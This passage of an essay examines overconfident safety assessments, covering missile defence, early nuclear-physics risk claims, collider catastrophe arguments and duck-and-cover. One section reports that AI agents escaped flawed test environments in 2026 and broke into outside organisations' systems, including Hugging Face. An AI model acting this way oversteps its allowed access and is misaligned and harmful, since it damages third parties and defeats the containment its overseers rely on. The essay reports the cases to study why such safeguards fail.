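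Defenders of the system think it can be useful without being perfect. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that missile defence deters attacks, protects important sites and gives leaders more time and options in a crisis. The Pentagon's 2022 policy review set similarly modest aims, such as making an attacker doubt that a small strike would succeed. The Pentagon's testing office says the system has shown it can defend against a small number of missiles with simple decoys when all its sensors are working. An interceptor that works half the time could make a one-missile threat much less attractive.

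The physicists' review doesn't refute this argument, because the value of deterrence is outside its scope. It still concludes that the current programme's drawbacks outweigh its potential benefits, which goes further than its technical analysis can support. Its strongest point about strategy is that a defence against nuclear missiles gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, but rivals respond to it straight away. Russia has announced new weapons to get past American defences, and China is building hundreds of silos that could hold missiles. A partial defence could lower the risk from North Korea while raising the risk of a much larger war.

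President Donald Trump's Golden Dome revives the wider ambition of 1983. In May 2025, he said it would mean "forever ending" the missile threat to the United States, as quoted in Moric's *Dome of Delusion* (2025). He also promised that it would be operational before the end of his term for $175 billion, according to Science News' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ plan has a major obstacle*. The plan includes satellites that ram missiles while their engines are still burning, which the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) calls its most contentious element. Satellites keep moving around the Earth, so most are out of range at any moment. The American Physical Society calculates that it would take at least 1,600 satellites to stop one of North Korea's solid-fuel missiles, and about 16,000 to stop ten, even if the satellites fired almost automatically.

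Trump's promise at least has a date and a price, so people can check whether it was kept. UNN's *Trump's Golden Dome Could Become a Trillion-Dollar Bet* reports that the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, has also said he won't deploy the space interceptors unless they prove affordable and can be built in large numbers. The civil defence plans had no condition of this kind. The official estimate has risen to about $185 billion through 2035, while the Congressional Budget Office puts the cost of a large system at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The two figures cover different periods, and they may also be for different designs, because the Pentagon has not published its plans in detail.

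The programme's initial goals have also narrowed. Its leaders now say they will start by defending against attacks on the country's leadership or attacks by a newer missile power such as North Korea, according to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*. The chair and a co-chair of the physicists' review wrote that article, so it isn't independent of the review. Starting with the easier task is sensible, but officials would be avoiding an admission of failure if they later called the system a success without mentioning that they had promised to end the missile threat altogether.

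### Why a chain reaction looked impossible

In 1940, *Scientific American* published J. Harrington's article "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", which reassured readers who had heard that uranium experiments might blow up New York. Harrington cited a recent French experiment in which neutrons from splitting atoms moved too fast to split many others, so the reaction died out. The French team warned that this result might hold only under the conditions of its experiment, a large mass of uranium under water, but Harrington wrote that most scientists thought it very likely held in general. Less than three years later, physicists in Chicago produced a self-sustaining chain reaction.

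In a blog post, *Don't Worry*, Anders Sandberg, one of Ord's co-authors, calls the article an honest account of what people knew. He thinks deliberate disinformation is unlikely because the American bomb project was still two years away. The argument failed because people could change the conditions. A material called a moderator slows neutrons enough to keep a reactor going, and even fast neutrons can split some isotopes, which makes a bomb possible. Sandberg concludes that evidence from known conditions is reassuring only if nobody can change those conditions, if the result extends smoothly to new ones, or if the danger requires the thing shown to be impossible.

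There is little sign of wishful thinking here. The French physicists were trying to produce a chain reaction, so they had reason to hope the reassuring conclusion was wrong, and they stated its limits carefully. Others left out those limits when they repeated the result. Some readers may have accepted the good news too easily, but we can't tell from Harrington's article. His claim also passed an important part of the test, because an experiment could refute it and soon did.

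The later fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere led to a more careful analysis. Physicists at Los Alamos found convincing reasons why the reaction would not spread, but recommended more work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In 1959, the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, had been prepared to stop if the chance of catastrophe was above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could find no calculation that might have produced this figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made it up and that it was far too high. A precise-looking probability can therefore be badly founded even when it overstates the danger.

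### Allowing for a mistake in the safety argument

The formula from Ord and colleagues adds the risk if a safety argument is sound to the risk if it is flawed, after multiplying each by its probability. Suppose a safety report claims that the chance of disaster is one in a billion. We think there is a 1% chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and that the chance of disaster would be one in a thousand if it did. Then

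P(disaster) = 0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the claimed risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Making the calculation inside the report more precise would hardly change the total.

A 1% chance of a flaw is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physics may have a lower error rate than medicine, but physicists also make serious mistakes. The designers of the nuclear bomb tested at Castle Bravo in 1954 understood the basic physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

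The most uncertain number is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. If that chance is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total falls to about one in 90 million. A bad proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous, and an opponent of a technology could get an alarming result just by choosing a high figure for this chance. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out a link between dropping a pencil and the end of the world. But without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. The formula is most useful when there is a specific way the disaster could happen.

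A second argument that reaches the same conclusion by a different route can strengthen a safety case. Suppose it also has a 1% chance of a flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk in the example drops to about 1 in 10 million. If both rely on the same mistaken assumption, the second argument adds much less.

The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva, combined several arguments to rule out a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Any tiny black holes the collider made should evaporate immediately. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they were both stable and uncharged, the dangerous kinds would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues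 thought the combination was much stronger than any one argument alone, but still wanted more work on the chance that the arguments shared an error.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who helped write that safety case, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Such a number may be correct within a physical theory. But nobody could justify being certain enough of the theory, the model and the calculations to use it as the overall probability of disaster. The published safety case was more careful and gave no overall probability.

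### The collider that might have destroyed the Earth

An earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in New York, provides a documented case of an assurance that went beyond its evidence. Before it opened in 2000, some people worried that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. Two groups of physicists argued that the collider was safe because cosmic rays cause similar collisions, and the Moon and stars have survived them.

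One group put the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life below 2 in 100 million and called this limit "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied the limit by the six billion people then alive and got an expected toll of up to 120 deaths. He thought the government would never have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, and argued that a small chance of killing everyone was at least as bad. The leader of the panel for CERN, the European physics laboratory, called this multiplication "absurd", but it is an ordinary expected-value calculation, and counting future generations would make the toll higher.

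The other group described limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later suggested why the margin could have seemed comfortable. On the group's most cautious assumptions, if the collider were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have created about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, making its survival practically impossible. But if the collider had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, cosmic rays should have created about one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of escaping. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster but is only weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

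After Kent's criticism, this group removed the reassuring phrases, improved its calculation and said it wasn't trying to decide how much risk was acceptable. Its most cautious limit was now 1 in 100,000, which still allowed an expected 60,000 deaths. Kent understood that the government had authorised the collider partly on the basis of the original version. He knew of no attempt to seek approval again, and in 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected paper.

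The defenders' case was better than it looks from these numbers, which are upper limits on the risk rather than estimates of it. All the evidence was consistent with a risk of zero. Established theory gave strong reasons to think that dangerous strangelets couldn't exist, and the second group considered those reasons sufficient without any evidence from the Moon. Kent agreed that if current theory was right, the risk was exactly zero. But he objected that the laboratories had also presented the astronomical limits as sufficient on their own, which they weren't.

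The claims were specific enough for an outsider to find the mistake, and one group of authors corrected it, which counts against wishful thinking. Kent himself attributed the "comfortable margin" to confusion. The failure to reopen the approval is more suspicious, because the people who decided what to do with the correction wanted the collider to run. They also didn't compare its risk with limits that already applied elsewhere. For some nuclear waste accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people, British rules required an annual risk below one in a million. Kent calculated that a similar standard for an accident that would kill everyone would require an annual risk below about 10⁻¹⁵. Still, the failure to reopen the approval could be ordinary bureaucratic inertia, since administrators rarely reopen decisions they regard as settled.

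The safety case also overlooked the fact that people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. No one noticed this flaw until the collider had been running for five years. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for it using evidence about when planets formed, and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion a year. The collider was probably safe despite the flaw, and if their argument is sound, the expected toll was less than one hundredth of a death a year.

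### AI systems that left their test environments

In 2026, AI developers also learned that some of their safeguards were weaker than they had thought. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests that it had set up incorrectly. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on a cybersecurity test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents should have been isolated from outside networks. Both developers have a motive to believe that their test environments are secure, because stricter isolation takes time and money, but that doesn't prove the motive influenced anyone. To show wishful belief, we would need evidence that staff dismissed warnings, or that those under pressure to finish the tests were more confident than colleagues with the same information. Plain error explains the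 disclosed facts at least as well. OpenAI reported another escape in September, which makes overconfidence more plausible, though the second failure could also have a new technical cause.

### Dismissing a safeguard that works

People can also reject a sound safeguard because the danger seems too great for anything to help. Ord and colleagues point out that wishes can bias a risk assessment in either direction, since advocates hope to find safety and protesters danger. Sandberg notes that campaigners for nuclear disarmament commonly claimed that a nuclear war would end humanity, when the likely result was millions or billions of deaths. Anyone who believed that claim would have seen no reason to build a shelter.

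The American advice of the 1950s to "duck and cover" is the best-known target of this attitude, and later generations treated it as a joke. Hiding under a desk is useless close to a nuclear explosion, but it can help further away, where broken glass is one of the main dangers. The flash gives people time to take cover, because the blast takes about half a minute to travel ten kilometres. In 2013, a meteor exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the force of a large nuclear weapon. The blast injured well over a thousand people, many with flying glass. One teacher who saw the flash told her class of more than 40 children to get under their desks. The windows shattered and badly cut the teacher, who had stayed standing, but none of the children.

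A single classroom is only an anecdote, but it agrees with what physics predicts. The mockery of duck and cover is well documented, but the reasons for it are less clear. Some critics may have felt that nothing could help. Others understood that the advice would save some people, but objected because they thought it made nuclear war seem acceptable. Their objection is about how the safeguard affects policy, and it could be right even if the safeguard works.

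A safeguard that protects only a small share of people can matter enormously against an existential risk. If a disaster would otherwise kill everyone, shelters that saved 2% of the world's population would leave about 160 million survivors, who might be able to rebuild. Such a safeguard is easy to dismiss, just as students in the refugee experiment undervalued saving 4,500 people in a camp of 250,000.
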